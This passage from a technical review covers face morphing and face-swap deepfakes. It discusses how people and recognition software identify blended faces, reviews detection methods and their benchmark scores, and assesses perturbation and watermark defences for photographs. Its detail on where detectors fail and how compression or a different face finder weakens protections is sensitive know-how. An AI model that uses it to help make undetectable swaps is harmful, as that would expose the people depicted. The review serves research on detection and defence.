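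Morphs also carry recoverable traces of both people. Caldeira, Neto and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Two-Faced Truth*, trained a detector to split each photograph into two lists of numbers and score how likely each list is to contain an identity. It multiplies the two scores, so it flags a picture only when both are high. On five kinds of morph, its error rate was between 2% and 4% at the setting where it misses morphs at the same rate as it flags genuine pictures. The paper suggests that the strength of each list might reveal each person's share of the morph, but does not test this. Other researchers try to rebuild the second person's face from the morph and a live photograph of the first, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, and NIST has added a test of this.

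### What people see

Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked 28 people to act as passport officers checking strangers. Each trial showed a photograph of a "traveller" beside a passport photograph, which was either the same person, a different person or one of five morphs between the two. The participants were not told about the morphs. They accepted 91% of genuine photographs and 8% of photographs of a different person. Morphs with 90% or 70% of the traveller's face were accepted about as often as genuine photographs. Acceptance fell to 68% for an equal mixture and kept falling as the traveller's share shrank to 30% and 10%.

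A second group of 42 people saw the same pictures after a short briefing with examples of morphs. They accepted equal mixtures only 21% of the time. Individuals spotted anywhere from 14% to 100% of these morphs, and skill at ordinary face matching was a poor predictor of who would do well. The briefing told people to look for flaws such as the ghost outline of another face, which helps only if the morph has such flaws. In a later study, *Face morphing attacks*, which used more realistic morphs, participants were poor at spotting them and training did not significantly help. *Face morphing attacks* also points out that Robertson and colleagues compared each morph with only one of the two people in it, so the 68% figure does not measure how often the same picture would pass for both.

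All these viewers were looking at strangers. People who know a face can recognise it across very different photographs, and they also divide a series of morphs differently. *Newly learned categories induce pre-attentive categorical perception of faces* credits Beale and Keil (1995) with the first report of a sharp boundary between two familiar faces. Their participants saw two neighbouring morphs, then a third picture identical to one of them, and had to say which one it matched. They did better when the two morphs lay on opposite sides of the boundary between the two people than on the same side. Physically equal steps therefore looked larger where one person became the other. Robertson and colleagues note that with unfamiliar faces this effect seems to need prior training on both identities.

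The boundary also moves if the viewer knows only one of the two people. In *How familiarity warps representation in the face space*, participants named faces from morph series that ran between people they knew to different degrees. They tended to identify the midpoint face as the less familiar person, with an effect of 8.7% in one experiment and between 12.6% and 19.8% in another. Apparently, a friend's face must make up more than half of the morph before people recognize the friend. By the same logic, the source person's family might not recognize anyone in a half-swapped face, while a stranger comparing it with a photograph might accept it as a match.

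That does not make a half-swap anonymous, because these participants had to choose one name. Ngan and Grother show a morph of two well-known people and observe that viewers notice the resemblance to both.

### Identity leakage and weak swaps

Because of identity leakage, even a swap meant to be complete can mix the two faces. Some of the leakage comes from the network, as with the jawlines that Cheng and colleagues measured, but some would remain even if the network were perfect. *On Face Segmentation, Face Swapping, and Face Perception* points out that moving a face into another person's photograph gives it different hair, skin tone and head shape. The program has to alter the face to fit, which makes it look less like the source person.

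*DiffSwap++* (Bondurant, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested face swaps with both recognition software and people. DiffSwap, an earlier diffusion-based swapper, often made only superficial changes to the target's face. When a recognition program searched 1,000 source photographs for the source person in each DiffSwap image, it ranked the right photograph first only 16.9% of the time, against 94.7% for the new method. Ten volunteers saw swaps beside the source and target photographs and rated them from 1 to 5. For keeping the source person's identity, DiffSwap got 2.46 and the new method 3.46, so the volunteers' scores were much closer together than the software's. DiffSwap also got the highest marks of the four programs for pose (4.11) and expression (3.57), probably because so much of the target's face remained. The study was small, was run by the new method's developers, and asked about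 likeness to a photograph rather than whether people would recognise someone they know.

SimSwap had the right source person ranked first in 90.3% of the same searches, although its swaps copied the target's jawline almost exactly in the test by Cheng and colleagues. Software can therefore identify the source person even when the target's outline leaks into the swap, and people who know the target may recognise the jaw, the hair or the ears.

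A partial swap can expose two people at once. The direct evidence comes from morphs. Ngan and Grother write that when an agency searches its database with a morph, the top results can include either or both of the people whose faces were blended, with scores that are high but lower than usual. A search with a frame from a half-swapped video could likewise lead to both the person originally filmed and the person whose face was added.

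### Is a smaller alteration a smaller harm?

Lowering the source person's share of the face does protect them to some extent. At a low enough share, recognition software stops matching the picture to them, and strangers stop accepting it as theirs. But the protection is not proportional to the reduction. In the passport experiment, going from a full likeness to a 70% likeness gave almost no protection, and in the idealised table above, a face with a 30% share still matches the source person.

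The target person has the opposite interest, because the less a program alters the face, the easier it is to recognise the person who was filmed. If the footage is intimate or degrading, a weak swap leaves that person exposed and may make a second person recognisable too. More people are at risk of being identified in the middle of the range, where a user might think the alteration moderate, than at either end.

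A low score from recognition software does not prove safety either. In *StyleID*, a method for anonymising photographs, Le and Carlsson (2022) define their lowest level of privacy as a change just large enough to defeat recognition software but barely noticeable to the human eye. A face swap could likewise stop software from connecting the picture with the person while friends still recognise them.

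These experiments measured recognition but not how the alterations affected the people shown. A reenactment that alters only a politician's mouth would score as almost no change of identity, but it could still make the politician appear to say something they never said.

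## How well can these swaps be detected?

Detection software identifies autoencoder swaps almost perfectly when they resemble the ones it was trained on, but some of the same programs do no better than guessing on videos from the internet.

A detector is usually a neural network that scores how likely a face or video is to be fake. Researchers mostly report its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine video. An AUC of 100% means every fake scores above every genuine video, and 50% is no better than chance. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off score above which a video is called fake, so a detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms in use.

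### Collections of autoencoder swaps

Most of the evidence comes from a few public collections:

| Collection | Genuine videos | Fake videos | Autoencoder swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 1,000 | 4,000 | One of four methods |
| DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) | 23,654 | 104,500 | Most of the fakes |
| Celeb-DF | 590 | 5,639 | All of the fakes |
| Celeb-DF++ | 590 | 53,196 | The 5,639 from Celeb-DF |

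For FaceForensics++, Rössler and colleagues ran the faceswap program at its default settings on YouTube videos and let software choose the training pictures. They also released each video in a lightly compressed version, which looks almost the same as the original, and a heavily compressed one. Social networks compress uploads, so the heavily compressed one is often closer to what a platform would have to check.

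Dolhansky and colleagues filmed 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to let software alter their faces, and used 960 of them in the DFDC collection. They made most of the fakes with autoencoders because most public deepfakes were made that way. They then altered about 79% of the test clips, for example by blurring or rotating the picture, laying text over it or adding a cartoon dog filter to the face.

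Celeb-DF's swaps are harder to detect because Li and colleagues improved the autoencoder process used to make them. They enlarged the generated face, matched its colours better, refined the masks and reduced the flicker. Early detectors relied on the flaws that these changes lessened. In 2025, Li and colleagues extended the collection as Celeb-DF++, which covers 22 methods. Eight swap faces, and the rest make a face follow another person's movements or a soundtrack.

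### A soft face in a sharp frame

Li and Lyu trained a detector for the mismatch in sharpness that enlarging a small generated face leaves, without using a single deepfake:

1. They collected 24,442 photographs of real faces.
2. For half of the pictures in each round of training, the program aligned the face, scaled it to a randomly chosen size and blurred it slightly.
3. It warped the face back into place, where it was now softer than its surroundings. Sometimes it pasted back the whole square and sometimes only the area between the eyebrows and the bottom of the mouth.
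4. The network learned to tell these pictures from untouched ones, using crops that included a strip of the surroundings.

DeepfakeTIMIT contains face swaps from two models, one with 64-pixel faces and one with 128-pixel faces. The best of four detection networks tested on it had an AUC of 99.9% on the smaller faces and 93.2% on the larger ones. Another network's AUC fell from 84.6% to 57.4%.

The trace fades as networks draw larger faces, because those faces need less enlarging. Disney's network draws faces at 1024 by 1024, so the program would have to shrink them, and most of this mismatch would disappear. *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2022) lists a later version of Li and Lyu's detector at only 69.3% on Celeb-DF.

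### The blending boundary

Every swap joins parts of two pictures. Even after blending, the two sides may differ in colour, sharpness or the position of the features. Shiohara and Yamasaki train a detector on such differences by blending real faces with themselves:

1. The program makes two copies of one genuine frame, a "source" and a "target".
2. It slightly changes the colours, the brightness or the sharpness of one copy, chosen at random.
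3. It resizes the source copy a little and shifts it, so that the features no longer line up exactly.
4. It draws a mask around the face, distorts its outline and softens its edge.
5. It multiplies the mask by a strength of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Half of the examples get full strength.
6. It blends the copies, and the network learns to label the result as fake and the target copy as real.

The blend uses the same formula as an opacity control, and the result shows the same person with a barely visible join. An earlier detector, Face X-ray, trained on blends of two different people, which required a search for faces with similar landmarks. Shiohara and Yamasaki suspect that occasional bad pairings made those fakes too easy to spot. Their method needs no search, and they expect its harder examples to teach the network general signs of blending rather than the faults of one program.

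The detector was trained only on genuine videos from FaceForensics++ and the blends made from them. Its AUC was 99.99% on that collection's autoencoder swaps, 93.18% on Celeb-DF and 72.42% on the DFDC clips. Li and colleagues tested the same method for Celeb-DF++ and got only 79.4% on Celeb-DF. Both teams trained on FaceForensics++, so the 14-point difference probably comes from how they prepared the images and trained the network.

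Joining two pictures can also leave geometric errors. *Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses* (2018) estimates the 3D pose of the head from the face and looks for errors that the pasted region introduces. Li and Lyu report a score of 89.0% for this method on 98 videos, and suggest that the signal may be weak when the face looks straight ahead.

### Patterns from the upsampling layers

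When the decoder enlarges its maps, the four values in each two-by-two patch come from four different maps. If one of those maps tends to have slightly higher values than the others, the same pixel in every patch comes out slightly brighter. This leaves a faint, regular grid on the face that is hard to see but can be measured.

A detector can look for such patterns by separating fine detail from the broad picture, for instance with a wavelet transform. In its simplest form, the transform replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average and half their difference, so 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.75 and 0.05. Doing this across and down the picture gives one small, coarse picture and three detail pictures, in which a regular grid appears as the same small difference repeated.

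*FSBI* (2024) builds a detector on this idea. It blends a real face with itself, as Shiohara and Yamasaki do, applies a series of wavelet transforms to the blend, and combines the resulting features. An image network then learns from these features to label pictures as real or fake. No decoder generated any part of these training fakes, so they contain no upsampling grid. The network therefore learns general differences in fine detail, and would detect a grid only if it resembled those differences.

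NPR, a detector for still images, targets the traces of upsampling more directly. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that its AUC was 98% on the data from its original paper and 53% on images that people had shared online. Autoencoder swaps may be particularly hard for this approach because the program rotates and enlarges the face after the decoder generates it, which blurs the grid pattern left by upsampling.

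### Flicker between frames

A swap program usually treats each frame separately, so small errors in the landmarks make the face tremble. FTCN, a detector that Shiohara and Yamasaki include in their comparison, concentrates on changes over time:

1. The network receives a run of frames stacked into a block, with width, height and time as its three dimensions.
2. In an ordinary video network, each filter covers several neighbouring pixels over several frames. In FTCN, each filter covers one pixel position over several frames.
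3. A filter of this kind cannot respond to an edge or a blur within one frame, so the network has to rely mainly on how each point changes.
4. The network gives the whole run one score.

Suppose a lamp slowly brightens someone's cheek. In genuine footage, a pixel's brightness over four frames might be 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63. In a flickering swap, it might be 0.60, 0.64, 0.59 and 0.63. Each value would look normal in a single picture, so a detector would have to compare frames to notice the irregular changes.

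FTCN scored 86.9% on Celeb-DF and 71.0% on the DFDC clips. It needs consecutive frames, so it does not work on a photograph or a single screenshot. PwTF-DVD, a 2025 detector, still uses this approach. It measures how quickly individual pixels fluctuate and reaches 92.3% on Celeb-DF++.

### The person underneath

Some of the target person's identity usually leaks into the finished face. Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *Implicit Identity Driven Deepfake Face Swapping Detection*, use two identity embeddings of the same face to look for it. An ordinary recognition network supplies the first, which describes who the face looks like. A second network learns to find the person underneath:

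1. For genuine pictures, training pulls the second embedding towards the first, since there is only one person to find.
2. For fakes, training pushes the two apart.
3. Where the researchers know whose footage a fake came from, they label it with the target person's name, and the network learns to group it with genuine pictures of that person. Where they don't know, it learns to give all frames of one video similar embeddings.
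4. A small classifier reads the difference between the two embeddings and decides whether the picture is fake.

The loss for the first two steps is:

L = average similarity for fakes − average similarity for genuine pictures

If the two embeddings have a similarity of 0.6 for both fake and genuine pictures, the loss is 0. If training lowers the similarity to 0.1 for fakes and raises it to 0.9 for genuine pictures, the loss is −0.8.

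This detector was about average in Li and colleagues' tests for Celeb-DF++, scoring 80.7% on Celeb-DF and 75.6% on the larger collection. When they trained it on autoencoder swaps and tested it on SimSwap, it scored only 56.5%, although SimSwap copies the target person's jawline almost exactly. The second network has probably learned how identity leaks from autoencoders, and SimSwap leaks it differently.

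Another approach compares the face with the hair, ears and neck around it, which a swap normally doesn't change. One version of the detector in *DeepFake Detection Based on the Discrepancy Between the Face and its Context* (2020) labelled 95.4% of genuine pictures correctly but detected only 31.7% of swaps made with FSGAN.

### Behaviour

A swapped video gives A's face B's habits. If A usually tilts her head before answering a question and B never does, a program that had analysed hours of genuine footage of A could in principle detect that the tilt is missing. This would work much better for politicians and actors than for private individuals, because there is far more footage of them to learn from.

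LipForensics, which Shiohara and Yamasaki also list, looks for a simpler fault, mouth movement that is irregular for anyone:

1. A network first learns to read lips, so its internal features come to describe how mouths move during speech.
2. The detector passes a suspect video's mouth movements through this network.
3. A further stage learns, from genuine and fake videos, which sequences of these features are irregular.

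The detector scored 82.4% on Celeb-DF, but it only works when someone is speaking, which rules out many intimate videos. Checking for a person's habits is also no safeguard against a skilled impersonator, such as the actor in the Tom Cruise clips.

### The 2020 challenge

Dolhansky and colleagues used their collection for a public competition that 2,114 teams entered. The final test had 10,000 clips that no team had seen. Half came from the DFDC process and showed 260 new people, and the other half came from the internet.

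Each program had to give the probability that a clip was fake. The score was the log loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the program gave to the correct answer. A perfect program scores 0, and one that gives a probability of 50% every time scores 0.69. About 40% of the entries scored worse than 0.69.

The winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 0.4279, the same as a program that always gives the right answer a probability of 65%. The score was 0.1983 on the DFDC clips alone, equivalent to a probability of 82%, and 0.6605 on the internet videos, equivalent to 52%. The best AUC on the internet videos was 73.4%. The winning program classified one frame at a time and was trained on pictures with parts of the face removed.

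### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Detectors have improved greatly on the old collections since then. The table shows the best of them beside older ones, with AUC on earlier and newer material:

| Detector | Earlier material | Newer material | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 detectors | 80.9% (Celeb-DF) | 73.8% (Celeb-DF++) | Li and colleagues |
| ForAda | 95.7% (Celeb-DF) | 75.1% (Celeb-DF++) | Li and colleagues |
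| Effort | 93.8% (Celeb-DF) | 85.1% (Celeb-DF++) | Li and colleagues |
| GenConViT | 96% (data from its own paper) | 63% (internet videos) | Chandra and colleagues |
| FTCN | 87% (data from its own paper) | 50% (internet videos) | Chandra and colleagues |
| DFD-FCG | 94.3% (Celeb-DF++) | 49.8% (DF26) | Shykula and colleagues |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3% (Celeb-DF++) | 63.1% (DF26) | Shykula and colleagues |
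| GenD-PE | 89.9% (Celeb-DF++) | 69.7% (DF26) | Shykula and colleagues |

Li and colleagues, and Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues in *DF26* (2026), tested only detectors trained on FaceForensics++. A score of 95.7% on Celeb-DF is a real achievement because the detector had never trained on those swaps.

The internet videos total 45 hours and were flagged as suspicious by people in 2024, mostly through a free checking service for journalists and the public. Chandra and colleagues report in their summary that AUC fell by 50% for video, but the scores in their table give a drop of about 41%. The three open detectors they tried on video had little or no ability left to tell fake videos from real ones. The best commercial detector judged 78% of the videos correctly, with an AUC of 79%. After further training on part of the collection, the open detector GenConViT came close to that accuracy, at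 75%, with an AUC of 82%.

The commercial lead is also small for still images. The best commercial tool judged 82% of that collection's images correctly. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised a simple open detector's score from 63% to 81% by retuning it, so some of the reported gap came from poor tuning. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) also cites audits of commercial tools on political deepfakes and blinded tests of public checking services, which found a similar shortfall.

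DF26 contains 2,420 clips from seven recent video generators, and none of the clips is a face swap. A model generated each whole scene, so there is no pasted face, no boundary and no target person underneath. A score near 50% on DF26 is therefore no evidence that a detector would miss an autoencoder swap, but it does mean that a platform can't rely on a face-swap detector to find every kind of fake.

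### Why the scores fall

Detectors learn the marks that particular programs leave. Li and colleagues trained eight detectors on only the autoencoder swaps in Celeb-DF and tested them on seven one-photo swappers. The average AUC ranged from 89.4% on MobileFaceSwap down to 65.7% on SimSwap and 62.9% on GHOST. Effort, which adapts a general-purpose image model called CLIP, scored above 92% on all seven. A detector built on a general-purpose model seems to depend less on the marks of any one program.

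Newer training data recovers part of the loss. Chandra and colleagues found that GenConViT and FTCN were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models. Further training that included such videos reduced the difference to 5.4%. The gain depends on which generator the new videos come from. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on videos from one generator at a time and tested it on all seven. Its average AUC rose from 76.0% to 82.3% after training on one generator, hardly changed after training on another, and fell to 72.3% after training on a third.

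Compression removes the fine detail that contains many traces of a swap. Li and colleagues measured the eight detectors on single frames from Celeb-DF++. Their average AUC was 71.7% at the original quality, 68.2% with stronger compression and about 64% with the strongest. The AUC of one detector, Effort, fell from 83.0% to 70.1%.

Good scores on a test collection may also mean less than they seem to. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) took DINOv3, a general image network not trained to find fakes, and kept its weights fixed. They trained only a linear classifier on its features, using Celeb-DF, and tested it on Celeb-DF++. It scored 79.7%, beating all but one of eight specialised detectors (Effort, at 83.0%). They conclude that such collections largely reward a general understanding of images. The 79.7% is somewhat optimistic, because it comes from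 the best of the network's many layers, and another layer scored 48.3%. Still, a simple classifier not designed to look for blending or warping should not come so close to purpose-built detectors if the test measured forensic skill.

The internet collection is also harder than an ordinary sample of online video. People tended to submit clips they couldn't judge themselves, so it probably contains few obvious fakes or obviously genuine videos. A detector might do better on all the videos a platform receives, but false alarms would then be a much larger problem.

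### Weak and partial swaps

Few experiments vary the degree of alteration. The collections in the first table label each video only as real or fake, not by how far a face has moved towards the source person. The closest evidence is from Chandra and colleagues, who found that accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake. Further training reduced the deficit to about 17%. Most video detectors are designed as if a fake video is fake throughout, which isn't true of a crowd scene with one swapped face.

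The same problem arises when a swap appears in only part of a video. If a detector scores 30 frames, giving 0.9 to the five that contain a swap and 0.1 to the other 25, the average is 0.23 and the video is classified as genuine. Li and Lyu average only the top third of the scores, which gives 0.5 here. This catches short swaps better, but it also makes a genuine video more likely to be flagged as fake because of a few mistakenly high scores.

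Judging by the traces they leave, how detectable weak swaps are should depend on how the user weakened them. Lowering the opacity weakens most traces in proportion. If the colours on the two sides of the join differ by 0.08 at full strength, they differ by 0.02 at an opacity of 25%, and three quarters of the original skin detail remains. At medium opacities, though, cross-fading creates double outlines, which are another trace. Shiohara and Yamasaki's detector should detect faint blends better than most, since half of the fakes it was trained on have reduced strength.

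Latent control differs in that the network redraws the whole face at every setting. Even with the source person's share set to zero in DeepFaceLab's AMP model, the result is a generated face pasted into the frame, with the same softness and join. A detector could correctly flag the video even though nobody's identity had changed.

The identity trace should grow with the degree of alteration. A face with only a 10% share of the source person has almost the same embedding as the target person, so the two embeddings used by Huang and colleagues would be nearly identical, as they are for a genuine picture. They should differ clearly at a 50% share. The difference is largest at a full share, but only if enough of the target person remains for the second network to detect.

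A detector's score therefore gives little information about how far a face has changed. Someone who wants to know whether her face is in a video needs both a detector's result and a comparison of the video with photographs of her.

### Which program, and whose face?

Attribution goes beyond detecting a fake to identifying which program made it. A classifier can do this with one output for each candidate program instead of two outputs for real and fake. Li and colleagues list a dataset built for attribution, DFDM, which has 6,450 swaps from five autoencoder models, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. Programs can differ in the size of the generated face, the shape of the mask and how they match colours, and each of these differences could help a classifier tell them apart.

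Such a classifier has to choose from its list, so it will assign a swap from a sixth program to one of the five unless it has a "none of these" option. Many programs share code, so their swaps may be hard to tell apart. Each user also trains new weights for each pair of faces, so two swaps from one program may carry different marks. Even a correct answer may not identify the maker, since a program as popular as DeepFaceLab has a very large number of users.

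Investigators may also want to identify the target, the person originally filmed. Huang and colleagues train their second embedding to match the target, so in principle an investigator could compare it with photographs of candidates. They evaluate it on distinguishing real faces from fake ones, which is easier than identifying a person. An autoencoder's narrow code also loses most of the target's identity, so a good swap may leave little of it to recover from the face itself.

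The rest of the frame is more useful, because it normally stays as filmed and the original video may still be online. Chandra and colleagues' analysts used reverse image search to find the source of suspicious material, then compared the two. When this works, it shows the original face exactly and proves the alteration without a detector. It can also expose the person in the original footage, who may have as much reason to want privacy as the person whose face was added.

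### What people notice

Rössler and colleagues showed 143 people, mostly computer science students, 60 pictures each, with two to six seconds per picture. Half were fakes, made by autoencoder swapping, an older graphics-based swap or a reenactment method. The participants correctly identified 72% of uncompressed pictures as real or fake, 71% of lightly compressed ones and 61% of heavily compressed ones. The time limit made no significant difference.

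Shykula and colleagues showed silent five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, most of them students at technical universities. On Celeb-DF++, the volunteers recognised 74.5% of the fakes and 75.5% of the genuine videos. According to the published counts for each method, they caught 83% of the fakes that animated a face but only 59% of the face swaps. They recognised the autoencoder swaps from the original Celeb-DF in just 40 of 84 answers (47.6%), a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 58%.

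These viewers called only a quarter of the genuine videos fake, so they were not simply guessing. But they missed about half of the autoencoder swaps, even though researchers had made those swaps by 2019. The one-photo swappers InSwapper and HifiFace fooled people slightly more often. Viewers recognised 43.5% and 41.7% of their swaps, respectively.

Software and people also differ in which fakes they detect. Viewers recognised only 25.2% of the fakes from one generator in DF26, and they mistook genuine videos for fakes about as often. Three detectors had AUCs between 79% and 84% on that generator's clips.

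Trained analysts do better, partly because they can investigate. In Chandra and colleagues' project, analysts searched for original sources and read fact-checkers' reports, which nobody has time to do for every video on a platform. A second check of 243 videos gave a different label 6.6% of the time, from which Chandra and colleagues infer that analysts are at least 90% accurate. Agreement alone doesn't establish that accuracy, because two analysts can make the same mistake.

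### What a false-alarm rate means for a platform

Suppose that people upload 10 million videos a day to a platform and that one in a million contains a face swap. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that the real proportion may be lower still. The platform has a detector that catches 90% of swaps and wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos:

| | Videos per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Face swaps | 10 | 9 |
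| Genuine videos | 9,999,990 | About 100,000 |

Only about one alarm in 11,000 is correct. If a reviewer needs a minute for each flagged video, checking the day's alarms takes almost 1,700 hours. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one genuine video in a million.

Ordinary test results hide this, because test collections contain far too many fakes. Dolhansky and colleagues therefore propose a weighted precision:

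weighted precision = TP / (TP + α · FP)

TP is the number of fakes the detector flags in the test, FP is the number of genuine videos it flags, and α is how many times rarer fakes are on the platform than in the test. On a test with 1,000 fakes and 1,000 genuine videos, the detector above would flag 900 fakes and 10 genuine videos, so its ordinary precision would be 99%. With α at one million, its weighted precision would be 0.009%. Dolhansky and colleagues applied a much smaller α of 100 to the challenge entries, and precision still fell steeply.

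The same detector is far more useful on videos that people have already reported. If 200 out of 1,000 reported videos are swaps, it flags 180 swaps and eight genuine videos, so 96% of its alarms are correct. But those error rates are optimistic. A detector that was right 78% of the time on both kinds of video, about the level of the best commercial tool on the internet collection, would flag 156 swaps and 176 genuine videos. More than half of its alarms would be wrong, and 44 swaps would stay up.

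## Can photographs be protected before a model is trained on them?

People can protect photographs to some extent, but only before posting them. Slight changes to a picture can make face-finding software fail on it, or leave a hidden mark that reappears in the swaps of any model trained on it. Both methods have worked in laboratory tests.

A shared-encoder model needs hundreds or thousands of usable pictures of the source person. A defence can work when software finds and aligns the faces, when the network learns from them, or when the trained network generates the swap. The source person controls only her own photographs, so she can't interfere at the last stage, when the network receives only frames of the target person.

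### How the changes work

Neural networks react to faint patterns that people do not notice. Most protective methods look for a change δ to a picture x that solves this problem:

maximise error(network(x + δ)), with no colour value changing by more than ε

The calculation resembles training, except that the program adjusts the picture instead of the network's weights. It works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the error, moves every value a small step in that direction, undoes any change beyond the limit, and repeats. Colour values run from 0 to 255. With a limit of 8, a value of 120 can end up between 112 and 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the range.

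### Making face finders fail

Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, proposed spoiling potential training data by making face detectors fail. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in a paper of the same name, developed this into a method called FacePoison, with a perturbation limit of 8. Face detectors vary in design, but most build on one of a few standard networks, so FacePoison disturbs that network's internal features instead of the detector's final output.

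Zhu and colleagues tested five face detectors on a standard set of photographs, using a score that combines how many faces a program finds with how many of its detections are real faces. The detectors scored between 94.0% and 98.7% on untouched pictures. FacePoison reduced every score to 5.0% or less, while random noise of the same strength made almost no difference. The scores were still only around 10% after JPEG compression at quality 50, and below 6% after processing that imitated Facebook's and Twitter's. Shrinking the pictures to as little as half size also had little effect.

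Those results are for changes tuned to the face finder that then processed the picture. Changes tuned to RetinaFace left the other four finders at 90% or above. Three of the finders share a base network, and changes tuned to any one of them lowered the other two to 21% or less.

The researchers then trained 315 autoencoder models, using seven designs, three pairs of people and the five finders. For every combination, they trained one model on clean pictures, one on pictures with random noise and one with FacePoison applied to one person's pictures. They scored the resulting swaps by structural similarity (SSIM), apparently to the swaps from the clean model. Random noise gave scores of about 89% to 93%. With FacePoison, the original Reddit design scored between 63% and 84%, depending on the finder.

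With the face finder YOLO5Face, four of the seven designs fell below 4%. The finder detected no faces, so the training images were black squares and the models learned to draw those. Someone making a swap would notice this immediately and could try another finder. Where the effect was milder, the scores do not show whether the source person was still recognisable, because SSIM measures picture similarity and the study had no viewers judge the swaps.

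Protecting only some of the pictures was much less effective. When FacePoison altered a fifth of the training faces, SSIM was still around 90%, about the same as with random noise.

Video matters because a few minutes of footage can supply thousands of training pictures, but protecting it takes time. On one consumer graphics card, FacePoison took an average of 7.47 seconds per frame, or almost four hours for a minute of video at 30 frames per second. A faster version calculates the change for one frame and moves it along with the face through the next few. It takes 0.27 seconds per frame, or about eight minutes for the same clip. However, the faster version leaves faces easier to find, with an average score of 34.5%, compared with 5.5% when the program treats every frame separately.

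### Spoiling the alignment

After finding a face, the program marks its landmarks and uses them to rotate and scale the crop. *Landmark Breaker* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) attacks this step. A landmark finder usually produces a map for each landmark, showing how likely the landmark is to be at each point in the picture. Landmark Breaker changes the picture, within a limit of 15, so that the new maps resemble the original ones as little as possible.

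The table gives the average landmark error as a share of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. Without protection, the error was 0.09 or less for all three finders.

| Landmark finder | Uncompressed | JPEG, quality 75 | JPEG, quality 50 | Video compressed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| HRNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| AVS-SAN | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

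If the outer corners of the eyes are 100 pixels apart, an error of 0.87 means landmarks are placed 87 pixels from their true positions on average. The protection held up well under compression against two landmark finders but poorly against HRNet. It barely worked on finders it was not tuned to. For example, changes tuned to FAN raised HRNet's error only to 0.05.

Sun and colleagues fed the altered frames into models they had already trained. The experiment therefore shows that bad alignment spoils a swap when the footage is protected, but it doesn't test how training on badly aligned pictures affects a model. They also altered the pictures more than FacePoison does, leaving an SSIM of only about 0.8 against the originals.

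### Spoiling what the network learns

Another method lets the software find the face but makes the picture useless for training. Such pictures are called unlearnable examples. Surprisingly, the program adds changes that make the training error smaller:

minimise, over both the network and δ, error(network(x + δ), person's name)

The network learns to predict the name from a faint pattern in the picture and never properly learns the face. It then fails on ordinary photographs, which lack the pattern.

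Oh, Park and Lee (2026), in *Unlearnable Faces*, found that this protection mostly collapses under ordinary preparation of the pictures. Cropping discards any change outside the face, and resizing blurs away fine patterns. Their own method, LPID, confines the change to the face and passes every trial picture through a simulated crop and resize while it looks for the best pattern. This pushes the pattern towards broader shapes that survive. With a limit of 8, they measured how often a recognition network trained on the protected pictures named the right person out of 25:

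| Protection | After cropping and resizing | With JPEG compression first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 72.1% |
| Standard method, whole picture | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Standard method, face only | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| LPID | 6.8% | 20.8% |

Random guessing would score 4%, so LPID protects photographs almost completely when they are not compressed. JPEG compression at the fairly high quality of 85 noticeably weakens that protection.

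These were recognition networks, and the method may not work on face-swapping autoencoders. An autoencoder doesn't predict names, so a pattern that reveals the name gives it no shortcut. It has to reproduce the whole picture, including the pattern. If the pattern is consistent, the decoder will probably learn to draw a normal-looking face with the same faint pattern on it. The pattern would not stop a swap, but it could help identify one.

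### Marks that reappear in the swap

*FakeTracer* uses this effect, which its developers first tested with visible marks. In every training picture of one person, they put a blue circle on the tip of the nose and a red circle at a random place on the face. After training, that person's decoder drew the blue circle on every swap but never the red one. The decoder learned the blue circle as part of the face because it was always in the same place on the face, and did not learn the red one because its position changed from picture to picture.

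The finished method replaces the circles with two faint marks. One is a pattern that encodes eight binary digits and is meant to survive training. The other changes the blue values at a set of chosen positions and is meant to disappear. A checker who knows both marks reads a picture as follows:

| Lasting mark | Disappearing mark | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | A genuine protected photograph |
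| Present | Absent | A swap made from protected photographs |
| Absent | Absent | No evidence of a swap |

The developers trained models for six pairs of people with about 4,000 pictures of each person, and marked only the source person's. They counted the lasting mark as present when they could recover at least 75% of its digits:

| Test | Swaps recognised |
|---|---|
| All of the source person's pictures marked | 95% |
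| 75% marked | 80% |
| 50% marked | 58% |
| All marked, swapped faces 128 pixels across | 70–74% |
| All marked, swapped faces 64 pixels across | 55% |
| All marked, DeepFaceLab | 87% |
| All marked, swaps saved as JPEG at quality 25 | 93% |

Larger decoders learn the mark better, which helps because convincing swaps need larger faces and therefore larger decoders. Even when the training pictures were heavily compressed, 93% of swaps were still recognised.

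The method's weakness is that it would wrongly call about one in six real faces a swap, since it classified only about 84% of them correctly. The short code probably explains this, because random guessing gets at least six of eight binary digits right about 14% of the time. Eight digits also allow only 256 codes, far too few to give every user of a social network their own. A longer code would help with both problems, and the developers hope to make the mark carry more information.

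Marks do not prevent a swap, but they could show that its maker used a particular person's pictures. Checking for a mark requires only the video, whereas some other ways of tracing training data require access to the suspected model, which a home user can keep private. *FakeTracer* tested only full swaps, so it is unclear how well the mark would survive in a face that blends the source person's with the target's.

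### Distorting the finished swap

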